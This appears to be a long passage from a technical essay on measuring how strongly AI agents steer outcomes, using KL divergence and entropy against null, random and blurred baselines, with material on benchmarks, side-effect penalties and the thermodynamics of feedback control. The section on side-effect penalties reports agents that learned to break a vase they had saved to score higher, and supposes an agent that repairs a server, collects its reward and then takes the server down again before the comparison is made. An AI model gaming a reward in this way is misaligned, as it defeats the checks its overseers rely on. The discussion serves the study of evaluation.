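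Some goals also call for more entropy. One commenter imagined someone who wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible. There are more ways to arrange many holes than a few, so success makes the wall harder to predict. Wentworth answered that the code could give even longer descriptions to smooth walls. Another commenter described a programmer who speeds up a program that is clogging a server. The freed capacity goes to many different jobs, which makes the server's state more varied. The answer in this case was to measure the program's running time instead of the whole machine. Both answers work, but they require knowing what the person wanted, and a goal-free score is supposed to work without that knowledge.

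### How much change does a task require?

Evaluators usually know at least part of the goal, since they set the task. They can then ask how much of the KL divergence the task accounts for.

Suppose the baseline succeeds with probability $p$ and the system succeeds with a higher probability $s$. The KL divergence splits into one part for the success rate and two parts for what happens within successes and failures:

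$$D(P_\pi\|P_0)=s\log_2\frac sp+(1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-p}+s\,D_{\text{success}}+(1-s)\,D_{\text{failure}}.$$

$D_{\text{success}}$ compares how the system and the baseline distribute their successful runs among the different successful outcomes, and $D_{\text{failure}}$ does the same for failed runs. Neither can be negative, so the least possible divergence is

$$D_{\min}=s\log_2\frac sp+(1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-p}.$$

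A policy reaches this minimum by multiplying the baseline probability of every successful outcome by $s/p$ and of every failure by $(1-s)/(1-p)$. This makes success more likely without changing the relative probabilities among successes or among failures. Garrabrant's measure uses a minimum of this kind as the score, whereas here the evaluator subtracts it from the total. The excess, $D(P_\pi\|P_0)-D_{\min}$, is steering beyond what the task requires.

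For example, a user asks an AI assistant to book an afternoon meeting. Four of the eight free slots are in the afternoon, and the baseline picks a slot at random. The assistant books 3 p.m. in 93% of runs and each other slot in 1%, so it succeeds 96% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline. Raising the success rate from 50% to 96% requires a KL divergence from the baseline of at least 0.76 bits. The assistant's actual divergence is 2.44 bits, so the excess is 1.68 bits. If the assistant also emails the whole company in half its runs, regardless of the slot, and the baseline does so in 1%, the excess rises to 4.01 bits.

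Excess can come from doing a task well, so it isn't always a bad sign. Suppose a random policy completes a task cleanly in 1% of runs and sloppily in another 9%. An agent that always completes it cleanly has a KL divergence of 6.64 bits, but passing a pass-or-fail version of the task requires only 3.32. The other 3.32 bits are excess, and they come from completing the task cleanly every time. The minimum-change policy would still be sloppy nine times out of ten, because it keeps the random policy's ratio of clean to sloppy successes.

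The formula covers only tasks with two outcomes, success and failure. If the task has a graded score $u$, the smallest change to the baseline comes from multiplying each probability by $2^{\lambda u}$, rescaling the products to add up to one, and choosing $\lambda$ to match the system's average score. If the baseline is uniform, this gives Wentworth's target distribution, except that the system's average score sets the scale, which he left free.

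Researchers have used a similar comparison to study how training changes language models. Here the baseline is the model before training and the outcome is the model's answer. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones, with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce answers from elsewhere. The researchers used each method to teach a model with 3 billion parameters new tasks in mathematics, chemistry and tool use. For similar accuracy on the new task, supervised fine-tuning damaged performance on unrelated tests much more than reinforcement learning did.

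The KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task predicted the damage, accounting for 71% of the variation among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition test. When two versions start from the same model and reach the same accuracy, the minimum divergence is about the same for both, so the version with the larger total divergence also exceeds that minimum by more.

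In the image test, any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, and any odd digit for a picture of an odd one. Shenfeld and colleagues could therefore work out which set of correct answers was closest to the original model's. Supervised training on those answers preserved more of the model's old abilities than reinforcement learning did. This supports their view that the extra divergence from the original model, rather than the training method itself, explains the loss of old abilities.

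### An early experiment with small transformers

In March and April 2024, J Bostock, in the series *Independent AI Research*, tried both goal-free scores on very small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models. There were five models at each of four sizes, ranging from 18,000 to 402,000 parameters. The models first learned to continue a sequence that alternated between numbers from 0 to 7 and numbers from 8 to 15. A formula calculated each number from the previous 16, with a 2% chance of a random value instead.

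Bostock then let the models choose the numbers from 8 to 15, while the formula still supplied the ones from 0 to 7. A model got a reward if the formula's next number was 0, 2, 4 or 6. In a second version, the rewarded numbers were 0 and 4, and in a third, they were all except 3 and 7. To do well, a model had to use the sequence to choose a number that would make the formula produce a rewarded one. All the models did much better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

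For the baseline, Bostock took a model's reply to one sequence and attached it to the other sequences in a sample of 200. This made the policy blind, because the reply no longer depended on the sequence before it. The entropy score was the average entropy of the formula's next number with these reused replies, minus its entropy when each sequence was followed by the model's own reply to it. The KL score compared the next number's distributions in the same two cases.

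Bostock predicted the entropy score from a model's success rate $s$ alone, using the formula for $D_{\min}$ with $p$ as the share of the eight numbers that earned a reward. This assumes that the baseline is flat and that the model produces all the rewarded numbers equally often and all the unrewarded ones equally often. A model that favours certain numbers within either group should score higher than the formula predicts. If the task rewards everything except 3 and 7, for example, a model that produces 2 in 85% of runs and 3 in the rest has a success rate of 85%. The formula predicts 0.04 bits, but the model's entropy score against a flat baseline is 2.39 bits.

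Bostock used this gap to tell which reward a model had trained on. Suppose a model trained on 0 and 4 gets one of them 90% of the time and spreads its failures evenly. Against a flat baseline it scores 1.37 bits, exactly what its success rate on that task predicts. It also succeeds 93% of the time on the task that rewards 0, 2, 4 and 6, but that success rate predicts only 0.65 bits. The excess of 0.73 bits suggests that the model trained on a narrower task, whereas success rates alone might suggest the wider one. In the experiment, models trained on 0 and 4 sometimes did better on the wider task than models of similar size trained on it, but the entropy score still separated the two groups.

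The experiment also had several failures. Some models scored below the supposed lower bound on entropy reduction. Bostock attributed this partly to measurement error and partly to the assumption of a flat baseline, which was probably wrong. A tilted baseline can easily produce such a result. If half of the eight numbers earn a reward and the baseline picks a rewarded number 75% of the time, a model that picks one 90% of the time lowers the entropy by 0.34 bits, below the 0.53-bit minimum given by the formula with $p=0.5$.

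The resampled baselines succeeded quite often, apparently because the models had learned to favour numbers that tend to precede a rewarded one. A fixed habit like this carries over when the reply is moved to another sequence, so comparing against the baseline doesn't detect it. The high baseline success rates also made the minimum KL divergence unexpectedly small, and the KL score was worse than the entropy score at identifying the reward. Bostock couldn't include the models trained on six rewarded numbers in the comparison of the two scores, because they did too badly for the minimum to be calculated.

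Bostock also asked whether the models could estimate their own scores by using their predictions of the next number instead of the formula. Their estimates of the entropy score were about right for models trained on six rewarded numbers, but too low for those trained on four, and more so for those trained on two. Bostock suspected that the models that steered hardest had seen less varied examples during training, and so had learned to predict the rewarded numbers whatever happened. The estimates of the KL score were even worse. An evaluator relying on these estimates would tend to underrate the strongest steering.

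### Intention, usefulness and harm

The tidying and wrecking robots score alike against the flat baseline because both scores depend only on the probabilities in the two distributions, not on what the outcomes are. No formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish the useful change from the harmful one.

The number of bits also doesn't reflect how much an outcome matters. If the baseline is equally likely to save its work under any of 1,024 file names, an agent that always uses the same one has a KL divergence of 10 bits. If the baseline deletes a customer database half the time, an agent that always deletes it has a divergence of 1 bit. A safety rule that capped the divergence at 5 bits would forbid always using the same file name but permit always deleting the database.

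Measuring the reduction in the number of possible states also leaves out effort. A commenter on Wentworth's post described a wall of 100 cubbyholes and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. Each wants a single arrangement, so the reduction is the same for both, but filling the top row takes far more lifting. Wentworth replied that energy matters because people could have used it for something else, so a full accounting has to include the rest of the world.

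Neither score can identify an intention. The meeting assistant's 1.68 bits of unexplained steering might come from a habit of taking the first free slot after a certain hour, an effort to find a time that suits everyone, or an attempt to keep one colleague out of the meeting. All three would give the same score if they led the assistant to book 3 p.m. equally often.

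## What should the system be compared with?

Every score so far has taken the baseline policy as given, but an evaluator has to choose one.

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's server overnight. On 20% of nights the server is healthy. On 60% it has fault A, on 10% fault B and on 10% fault C, and a faulty server stays down until somebody applies the matching fix. Each night the agent can either wait or apply one fix (A, B or C). An unnecessary fix does no harm. The agent reads the error log and always picks the right move, so the server is running every morning. The table compares the agent with seven baselines. The outcome variable is whether the server is running in the morning.

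| Baseline | Question | Server running | Agent's gain (points) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null policy: always waits | What do the agent's actions change? | 20% | 80 | 2.32 |
| Random policy: picks one of the four moves | What does choosing add to merely acting? | 40% | 60 | 1.32 |
| Blurred policy: the agent's own mix of moves, without the log | What does this agent gain from its information? | 58% | 42 | 0.79 |
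| Best blind policy: always applies fix A | What is out of reach without information? | 80% | 20 | 0.32 |
| Earlier model: can't tell fault B from fault C | What did the upgrade change? | 90% | 10 | 0.15 |
| No deployment: an engineer is on call | What did the decision to deploy change? | 95% | 5 | 0.07 |
| Person: a skilled engineer at the same console | What does the agent do that a person wouldn't? | 100% | 0 | 0 |

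The null policy, under which the agent is deployed but only waits, is easy to confuse with no deployment. Suppose the agent's job is to watch a company's server. Under the null policy, nobody else is watching it. Without the agent, the company would have kept an engineer on call, who fixes nearly everything but sometimes sleeps through the alarm. A company deciding whether to keep the agent should compare it with that engineer. An evaluator who wants to know how much depends on the agent's actions tonight should compare it with the null policy.

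The score of zero against the skilled engineer means only that the system and the engineer get the same results, though both make an enormous difference to the server.

Which blind policy is best also depends on the standard. Always applying fix A gives the highest chance of a running server, but waiting does equally well if the standard is low entropy, because a server that is down 80% of the time is as predictable as one that is up 80% of the time. One theorem linking steering to information uses the blind policy that gives the lowest entropy as its baseline, and a more recent theorem uses a blurred policy.

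### Taking information away

To blur a policy, the evaluator decides which information $z$ it may keep and averages over the rest. If $s$ is everything the agent sees, the blurred policy is

$$\bar\pi(a\mid z)=\sum_s P(s\mid z)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

If the server agent keeps no information about the fault, it applies fix A on 60% of nights, waits on 20%, and applies each of the other fixes on 10%. The server then runs on 58% of mornings, 38 points more than if the agent always waited. Those 38 points come from the agent's mix of moves. The other 42 points of its 80-point gain over waiting come from matching the move to the fault.

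Blurring can also measure the effect of each source of information separately. Suppose the agent keeps an alarm that shows whether the server is faulty but not which fault it has. The agent then waits on healthy nights and chooses among its fixes in the usual proportions on faulty ones, and the server runs on 67.5% of mornings. The alarm adds 9.5 percentage points, and the log adds another 32.5.

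The blurred policy does worse than the best blind policy because it keeps the agent's mix of moves, which suits an agent that can see. A blind agent should give up on the rare faults. The gap between the agent and its blurred version therefore measures how much this agent relies on its information, which can be far more than it needs to achieve its result.

In runs with many steps, an evaluator can remove information by recording the agent's actions in one run and replaying them from a different starting state. Bostock's reused replies were a baseline of this kind. Replaying whole sequences gives different results from drawing each action separately. Suppose a safe's code is equally likely to be 11 or 22, and the agent reads the right code from a note. Replaying its keypresses from another run opens the safe half the time. Drawing each digit separately from the agent's overall frequencies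 opens it only a quarter of the time, because half the draws are 12 or 21, which the agent never enters. If the second draw can depend on the digit already entered, the safe again opens half the time.

Replay can exaggerate the value of information for language-model agents. Their commands contain ticket numbers and file names that may not exist in another run, so a replayed sequence can fail at its first command. Much of the measured gap between the agent and the replay would then come from the agent using the right ticket numbers and file names.

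Another option is to let the agent see the environment at the start and remove only the feedback. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) includes such a control in its ball-placement puzzles. The control sees the scene once and commits to a placement without first observing the consequences. Any puzzle it solves can be solved without feedback, but the control still has information from its first look at the scene.

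### What counts as a random action?

A random policy draws its actions from a fixed distribution, usually a uniform one, over a set of actions that the evaluator has to define. The 40% in the table comes from a baseline that chooses among four moves. If each fix instead has a four-letter name and the baseline types four random letters, it types any particular name once in 456,976 tries, so the server runs on 20% of mornings, as if nobody had touched the keyboard. If the baseline picks a random plan from a handbook in which every plan applies two of the three fixes, the server runs on 73% of mornings. The agent scores 2.32 bits against random keystrokes, 1.32 against random valid moves and 0.45 against random plans.

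All three baselines choose uniformly from some list of actions, and the environment doesn't determine which list is right. An evaluator who reports steering "relative to random" should therefore say which actions the random policy chose from. Choosing randomly among valid actions is usually the harder baseline to beat, because whoever wrote the list of valid actions has already removed most of the useless ones.

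*AutoPILOT* (2026), which tests agents on real-time games, reports results for a null agent, which does nothing, and an agent that sends random valid inputs. The null agent wins no tasks and the random agent wins 5.8%. The difference in partial progress is larger, with an average of 0.027 for the null agent and 0.258 for the random one. An agent that averaged 0.26 would therefore score far above the null agent but about the same as random inputs.

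Results like these help evaluate the test as well as the agent. After the first run of its random agent, *CogArena* tightened two of its criteria, dropped one and replaced another, because random keypresses had met them too easily.

Policy information capacity takes this use of random policies further. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, wanted to measure how hard a task is for reinforcement learning without training anything. They draw the parameters $\theta$ of a policy network at random, run each untrained policy for several episodes, and record the total reward $R$ of each episode. The capacity is the mutual information between parameters and reward:

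$$I(R;\Theta)=H(R)-\mathbb E_\theta\big[H(R\mid\Theta=\theta)\big].$$

This measure captures how far the choice of policy controls the reward. It is high when different policies earn different rewards and each policy earns much the same reward every time. A variant replaces the reward with a measure of how close an episode came to the best possible one. This variant tracked the difficulty of standard benchmark tasks better than the alternatives tested.

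The calculation doesn't involve a trained agent, so the capacity is the same for an expert and a beginner. A skilled agent may still be able to steer when the capacity is low. If a reward requires ten correct yes-or-no choices in a row and each random policy fixes its ten choices by coin tosses, only one policy in 1,024 earns the reward. The capacity is then 0.011 bits, although an agent that knows the sequence succeeds every time.

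The capacity also depends on how the random parameters are drawn. In the simplest test problem of Furuta and colleagues, a policy chooses once between two actions, one of which earns a reward. If the parameters vary widely around zero, nearly every policy sticks to one action, half of them to the rewarded one, and the capacity is close to 1 bit. If the parameters all lie very near zero, every policy chooses each action about half the time. Knowing which policy is acting then barely helps predict the reward, so the capacity is close to zero for the same problem.

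### When doing nothing passes the test

The silent agent passed 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks (38%). Zhu and colleagues found that it also passed 6% of the benchmark's retail tasks, and that a do-nothing agent passed 4.4% of WebArena, a test of web browsing. Another trivial agent, which answered every request by printing the whole database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks because its output also passed checks that required only a particular piece of text.

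τ-bench has a stricter score for reliability, the chance that an agent passes a task on every one of $k$ attempts. An agent with an even chance on each attempt passes four in a row only 6% of the time. The silent agent stays at 38% however many attempts there are, because it never does anything different.

Several capable models scored lower than an agent that stays silent, which passes 38% of the tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the same 50 tasks with one scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but at least seven models scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort (30%) and o3 (20%). Flawed tasks partly explain these low scores. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or answers that contradict the airline's policy. The 38% therefore measures how often silence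 matches the answer key, which may differ from how often refusing was right.

The benchmark's maintainers fixed some of these problems in March 2026, when they released a corrected version, τ³-bench. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, they now mark the original as outdated. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. However, *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) notes that the March release still grades airline tasks by the final database and any required text. A silent agent can therefore still pass every airline task that requires an unchanged database and no specific text. Retail grading now adds statements for a language model to check, but only 40 of the 114 retail tasks have any.

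Running a null agent is the easiest way to find out how many such tasks a benchmark contains. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers includes reporting results from trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test for general assistants, met that item, because it included results for a search engine.

### A baseline that rewards undoing good work

The choice of baseline matters even more when a system trains against it, as it does under the side-effect penalties mentioned earlier. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the penalized reward as

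$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. They compared three baseline states in small grid worlds.

The *starting-state* baseline is the environment as the agent first found it. With this baseline, an agent can be penalized for changes that others make. In one grid world, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to walk to a goal square, which it can reach equally fast with or without touching the dish. Agents trained with two of the three types of penalty took the dish off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat the sushi and irreversibly change the environment from its starting state.

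The *inaction* baseline is the state the environment would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would also eat the sushi in that case, so the agent has no reason to interfere. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes a similar comparison for optimization power, in which a fixed reference agent, possibly a null one, supplies a separate baseline distribution for every moment of the run.

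Inaction fails as a baseline in another grid world, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. Because the vase would have broken under inaction, the agent is then penalized at every step for having saved it. It gets the highest score by collecting the 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Agents learned to do this with five of the eight penalty formulas that Krakovna and colleagues tried. The same incentive could lead an agent in training to repair a server, collect its reward, and take the server down again before anyone compares the morning's state with the null policy's.

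The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action, removes the incentive. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline also contains an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. All eight formulas avoided the problem with this baseline. However, it can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase breaks several steps later, and by then the baseline also contains a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures, one with the last action and one without it, in which the agent does nothing more.

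An evaluator who only wants to measure steering can use both inaction baselines, because they measure different things. Whole-run steering is the net effect, so it misses reversals along the way. If an agent removes the vase and then puts it back, its steering of the vase over the whole run is zero, because the vase breaks either way. But comparing imagined futures at each step shows that the agent twice changed whether the vase would break.

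Doing nothing isn't always a neutral choice. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where taking no action at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. A baseline that follows the road would work better, but it has to be designed specifically for driving. Some researchers define inaction as the AI never having been switched on, which here would mean a parked car or a human driver.

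### Does the baseline require forgetting the agent?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objects that baselines of this kind are artificial. He starts from Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will arrive. To calculate the friend's optimization power, the visitor has to imagine a driver who turns at random, even though the visitor doesn't believe that would happen.

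Suppose the trip has ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route works. Arriving scores 15.8 bits if the baseline is a driver who turns at random, but only 0.01 bits if the baseline is the visitor's forecast, which gives arrival a 99% chance.

The visitor gets the larger figure only by forgetting that the friend is an agent while keeping every other belief about the city. Demski suspects that any general method for doing this would have to include a way to detect agents, since we can't forget one specific thing without first distinguishing it from everything else. If so, optimization power could help check agents that someone has already found, but not find new ones. Demski's alternative uses the observer's real beliefs. An observer regards something as optimizing a goal if the observer, when pursuing that goal, would copy its choice after learning what it was. This test requires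 no imaginary driver, but by itself it gives a yes or no rather than an amount.

The objection works against an observer who has only beliefs to go on, but an experimenter can put a different driver in the car. In a test of an AI agent, the software calls the model at a known point. The evaluator can replace the model there with a null or random policy and run the baseline instead of imagining it. The evaluator still has to say where the agent ends, but can do so by naming the component to swap.

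Demski's problem returns when nobody can swap the agent for a baseline. A forecasting model trained on records of a city where the friend always drives will predict that the friend arrives, whichever turns are taken. If an evaluator uses such a model to estimate the baseline, the predicted outcome distribution will already include the agent's steering, so the measured amount of steering will be too small.

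### Running the comparison

In the simplest design, already described, the environment is reset before every run and a random draw decides which policy takes charge. The draw evens out the mix of healthy servers and faults between the policies. It also protects against changes during the experiment, such as an update to a web service that both policies use.

Everything outside the policy should stay the same, including any simulated people. Otherwise an agent could score better only because its simulated customer was more patient. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* uses the same dated version of GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer for every method, and compares results only within one release of the benchmark.

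An evaluator who can choose the starting states needs far fewer runs if both policies start from the same ones. In the server example, the earlier model succeeds on 90% of nights and the best blind policy on 80%. With 100 runs of each on separate random nights, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 5 points. Running both on the same 100 nights reduces the standard error to 3 points, because the earlier model succeeds whenever the blind policy does, which makes the difference between their results vary less from night to night. An unpaired test would need nearly three times as many runs for the same precision.

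The analysis has to account for the pairing. *Learning by Doing* (2026), which tests ways of teaching agents new skills, estimates its uncertainty on τ³-bench by resampling whole tasks, keeping all the attempts at a task together. Treating four attempts at one task as four independent tasks would make the result look more certain than it is.

The comparison needs more than one run each of the system and the baseline, because the same policy can succeed on one run and fail on another from the same start. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ran three models 50 times on each of 200 customer-service tasks. GPT-5-mini had both successes and failures on 123 of the tasks, Qwen3-Next on 111 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 94. If the system succeeds once on such a task and the baseline fails once, luck in either run might explain the difference.

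Even with unlimited runs, a policy can change a larger share of runs than the difference between the two outcome distributions shows. GPT-5 passed 15 of the airline tasks and the silent agent passed 19. The totals differ by four, but the two agents' results could differ on as many as 34 tasks, if GPT-5 passed only tasks that the silent agent failed. In general, if the baseline succeeds with probability $p$ and the system with probability $s$, the share of runs with a different result lies between $|s-p|$ and the smaller of $s+p$ and $2-s-p$.

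A policy can change the outcome of every run and still score zero on steering if only the overall frequencies of outcomes are compared. Suppose a door starts open in half the runs and shut in the other half. The null policy leaves the door alone, while the agent always opens a shut door and shuts an open one. Under both policies, the door ends up open half the time. Comparing runs with the same starting state shows the difference, because the agent reverses the result in each group.

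Grouping runs by starting state doesn't help if the randomness comes later. Suppose the agent and a random baseline each toss a coin to decide where to leave the door. Their outcome distributions are then equal for every starting state. Whether the baseline would have left the door somewhere else in a particular run depends on how its coin would have landed, and we can't learn that from any number of runs.

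Sharing random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random draws, settles by assumption what counts as the same luck under both policies. This makes sense for a simulated fault or a shuffled list of customers, because both policies then face the same fault or the same list order. It makes less sense when a language model plays the customer. Once the two policies have sent different messages, the model uses the same seed to draw words from different sets of probabilities, so the customer's replies no longer reflect the same luck in any meaningful sense.

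## How does the physics of feedback control account for information?

The server agent outperforms its blurred version only because it knows which fault it faces. Physicists can put an exact value on such knowledge, at least when the system being steered is a molecule, a bead or an electron.

Physicists' account of information in feedback control began with a thought experiment by James Clerk Maxwell in the nineteenth century. A wall divides a box of gas in two, and a demon watches the molecules. It opens a hole in the wall only when a fast molecule approaches from the right or a slow one from the left. The left side warms and the right side cools, which seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics. If the demon opened the hole without watching the molecules, it would create no temperature difference.

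### One molecule and one bit

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the demon to a machine with a single molecule and a single yes-or-no measurement. Sagawa and Ueda (2011), in *Information Thermodynamics*, go through its cycle:

1. A molecule bounces around a box whose surroundings keep it at temperature $T$.
2. The operator slides a wall into the middle of the box.
3. The operator measures which half contains the molecule. Both are equally likely, so the result is worth one bit.
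4. The operator lets the molecule slowly push the wall to the far end of the empty half, lifting a weight on the way. The molecule takes in heat from the surroundings as it pushes.
5. The operator removes the wall, which leaves the box as it was at the start.

The extracted work is

$$W=\int_{V/2}^{V}\frac{kT}{V'}\,dV'=kT\ln 2,$$

where $V$ is the volume of the box and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 zeptojoules, or $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules.

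An operator who skips the measurement has to guess which way to move the wall. If one side ends up with a share $v$ of the volume, the average work is $\tfrac12kT\ln(2v)+\tfrac12kT\ln(2(1-v))$. This is negative unless the operator leaves the wall where it is, at $v=\tfrac12$, in which case it is zero. The best policy without a measurement therefore extracts no work, so the full $kT\ln2$ is due to the measurement.

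An unreliable measurement yields less work. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the mutual information between its reading and the molecule's position is 0.53 bits. The operator extracts the most work on average by stopping the wall when the side indicated by the sensor fills 90% of the box. This gains $kT\ln1.8$ when the sensor is right and loses $kT\ln5$ when it is wrong, for an average of $0.37\,kT$, which equals the mutual information in bits times $kT\ln2$. An operator who trusts the sensor too much and moves the wall to 99% averages only $0.22\,kT$, and at 99.9% the average is almost zero.

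### Where the cost is repaid

The cycle turns heat into work and leaves the box unchanged, so something outside the box must compensate. Daniel C traces this to the demon's memory. The laws of physics are reversible, so the final state of the whole world must determine where each molecule started. The gas no longer contains that information, so the memory must contain it. A demon with limited memory must eventually erase its records to continue.

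Physicists long disagreed about which step costs energy. Szilard and later Léon Brillouin thought it was the measurement. Charles Bennett argued that a measurement can be free but that erasing a bit always costs at least $kT\ln2$, a limit known as Landauer's principle. Sagawa and Ueda show that the split depends on how the memory is built:

$$W_{\text{measure}}\ge \Delta F_M-kTH+kTI,\qquad W_{\text{erase}}\ge-\Delta F_M+kTH.$$

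Here $H$ is the entropy of the measurement results, $I$ is the mutual information between the results and the system, and $\Delta F_M$ is the average change in the memory's free energy when it records a result. (Free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, and it limits how much work a system can supply at a fixed temperature.) With a lopsided memory, either step can require arbitrarily little work. But when we add the two inequalities, $H$ and $\Delta F_M$ cancel, so the total work required is at least $kTI$, which is enough to cancel the demon's gain.

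Daniel C also points out that an agent may already share information with the system it wants to control. The agent can use this information to lower the system's entropy without adding anything to its own memory. For language models, much of it comes from training. A model that learned a server's fault schedule in training could apply the right fix without opening the log, and an evaluator who counted only the information read during the run would miss the information from training.

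### The second law with feedback

Sagawa and Ueda's general result covers any system at a single temperature that starts in equilibrium:

$$W_{\text{ext}}\le-\Delta F+kT\,I.$$

$W_{\text{ext}}$ is the average work extracted, and $\Delta F$ is the change in the system's free energy. The first term, $-\Delta F$, is the most work the ordinary second law allows. $I$ is the mutual information between the system's state and the measurement result, measured here in nats, the natural-log unit (one bit is 0.693 nats). In Szilard's engine, $\Delta F$ is zero and $I$ is $\ln2$, so the engine reaches the limit.

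The extra term arises because an ideal measurement reduces the operator's average uncertainty about the system's state from $H(X)$ to $H(X\mid Y)$, a fall of $I$, without changing the system's energy. Given the result, the system therefore has $kTI$ more free energy on average. The operator then follows a fixed procedure for each result, and the ordinary second law applies to each procedure. To reach the limit, the operator must act slowly and use up all the information, so that the final state no longer depends on the result.

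Over several measurements, simply adding up the mutual information counts some of it twice. Suppose the operator reads the 10%-error sensor twice before moving the wall, with independent errors. Each reading on its own contains 0.53 bits about the molecule's position, which would make 1.06 bits about a position that has only 1 bit of entropy. In fact, the second reading adds 0.21 bits to the first, for a total of 0.74. The quantity that replaces mutual information in the second law is the transfer entropy, which counts only what is new at each step:

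$$I_{\text{tr}}=\sum_k I(X_k;Y_k\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{k-1}).$$

$X_k$ is the system's state at the $k$-th measurement and $Y_k$ is the result.

Transfer entropy also leaves out correlations that the controller creates by acting. If an agent tosses a coin, remembers the result and names a file after it, its memory and the disk share one bit of information, but the agent has learned nothing from the disk. An evaluator measuring how much information an agent took in should therefore not use the total mutual information between the agent's memory and the environment.

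A controller can take in information without using it well. In a model of continuous feedback in *Second-law-like inequalities with information and their interpretations* (2014), the rate of transfer entropy depends on how accurate the measurements are but not on how strongly the controller responds to them. In *When trajectory-based bounds fail*, Ruiz-Pino, Bellon and Prados (2026) compared the limits that three information measures set on extracted work, using a particle whose controller shifted a force field after each reading. Transfer entropy never gave the tightest limit. With accurate readings, the tightest limit came from a measure that uses the whole sequence of readings. Over a broad range of noisier readings, it came from a simpler measure that uses only how much each reading raises the mutual information between the particle's current state and the controller's current setting.

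### Two laboratory tests

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, built the first working version of a Szilard-type demon. They pinned a pair of joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface in water, where collisions with water molecules made the pair rotate at random. An electric field acted on the pair like a spiral staircase with a slope of about $1.1\,kT$ per turn, and the pair drifted down it when left alone.

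Every 44 milliseconds, a camera and a computer checked the particle's angle. If the particle was in a chosen region, the computer switched the field so that the particle tended to settle on the next step up. With a delay of 1.1 milliseconds between measurement and switch, the particle climbed. With delays much longer than the roughly 10 milliseconds it took to settle, it slid back down, because the measurement was out of date by the time the field changed.

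The particle was in the chosen region in 5.9% of checks, so each check provided 0.22 nats, or about a third of a bit. The particle gained $0.062\,kT$ of free energy per cycle beyond the work done on it, which is 28% of the limit. Sagawa and Ueda attribute the shortfall to the field switching suddenly instead of slowly, and to the computer not using the information when the particle was outside the region.

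Toyabe and colleagues also measured how well the feedback used its information. They ran the field's sequences backwards without feedback and recorded how often the particle ended up where reversing the original run would have put it. The sum $\gamma$ of these probabilities over the two possible sequences is 1 without feedback and at most 2 here. Szilard's engine reaches 2 because pushing the wall back always returns the molecule to the half where the operator found it. In theory, the average of $e^{(\Delta F-W)/kT}$ equals $\gamma$, where $W$ is the work done on the particle. The measured values of the two agreed over a broad range of delays, and $\gamma$ moved towards 1 as the delay grew.

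In *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (2014), Koski, Maisi and colleagues came closer to the limit. Their "box" was two tiny metal islands at about 0.1 kelvin, with one extra electron that was equally likely to be on either. A detector showed which island held the electron, and a quick voltage change trapped it there. The voltage then returned slowly to its starting value, and the electron absorbed heat as it began to hop between the islands again.

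Over 2,944 cycles, the engine extracted an average of $0.75\,kT\ln2$, or 75% of the limit for one bit. Cycles with correct feedback averaged about $0.9\,kT\ln2$. Koski and colleagues calculated that without the measurement, only half the cycles would succeed and the engine would lose an average of $1.55\,kT\ln2$ per cycle. These figures imply that about 3% of the actual cycles failed, each losing roughly $4\,kT\ln2$.

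The gap between measuring and guessing is therefore $2.30\,kT\ln2$, more than twice what one bit should allow. This doesn't break the second law, because guessing is a poor blind policy. Leaving the voltage alone takes no work, and measuring gains only $0.75\,kT\ln2$ over that. Blurring a policy has the same effect as guessing does in this example, so the gap between an agent and its blurred version can exceed any limit that assumes the best blind policy.

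An efficiency also depends on which information the experimenters count. *Lossless Brownian information engine* (2018) reports 98.5%, but it divides the work by the "available" information, which excludes the part that the feedback could not convert into work. That figure isn't comparable with Toyabe and colleagues' 28%, which is based on all the information measured.

### Information that helps a system persist

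Most of the information a system has about its environment may not affect how well it maintains its own existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to find the part that does. They define a viability function, which measures how well the system maintains its existence, and compare the actual course of events with a counterfactual one in which some of the correlation between system and environment has been scrambled. If viability is lower in the counterfactual, the scrambled information contributed to it. They call the information that the system needs to stay viable *semantic information*.

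Suppose a simulated animal receives 3 bits about its surroundings. One bit encodes whether food is to the left or right, and the other two encode the colour of the sky. If the animal survives just as well with the colour scrambled, but half as often with the food's direction scrambled, only 1 of the 3 bits is semantic.

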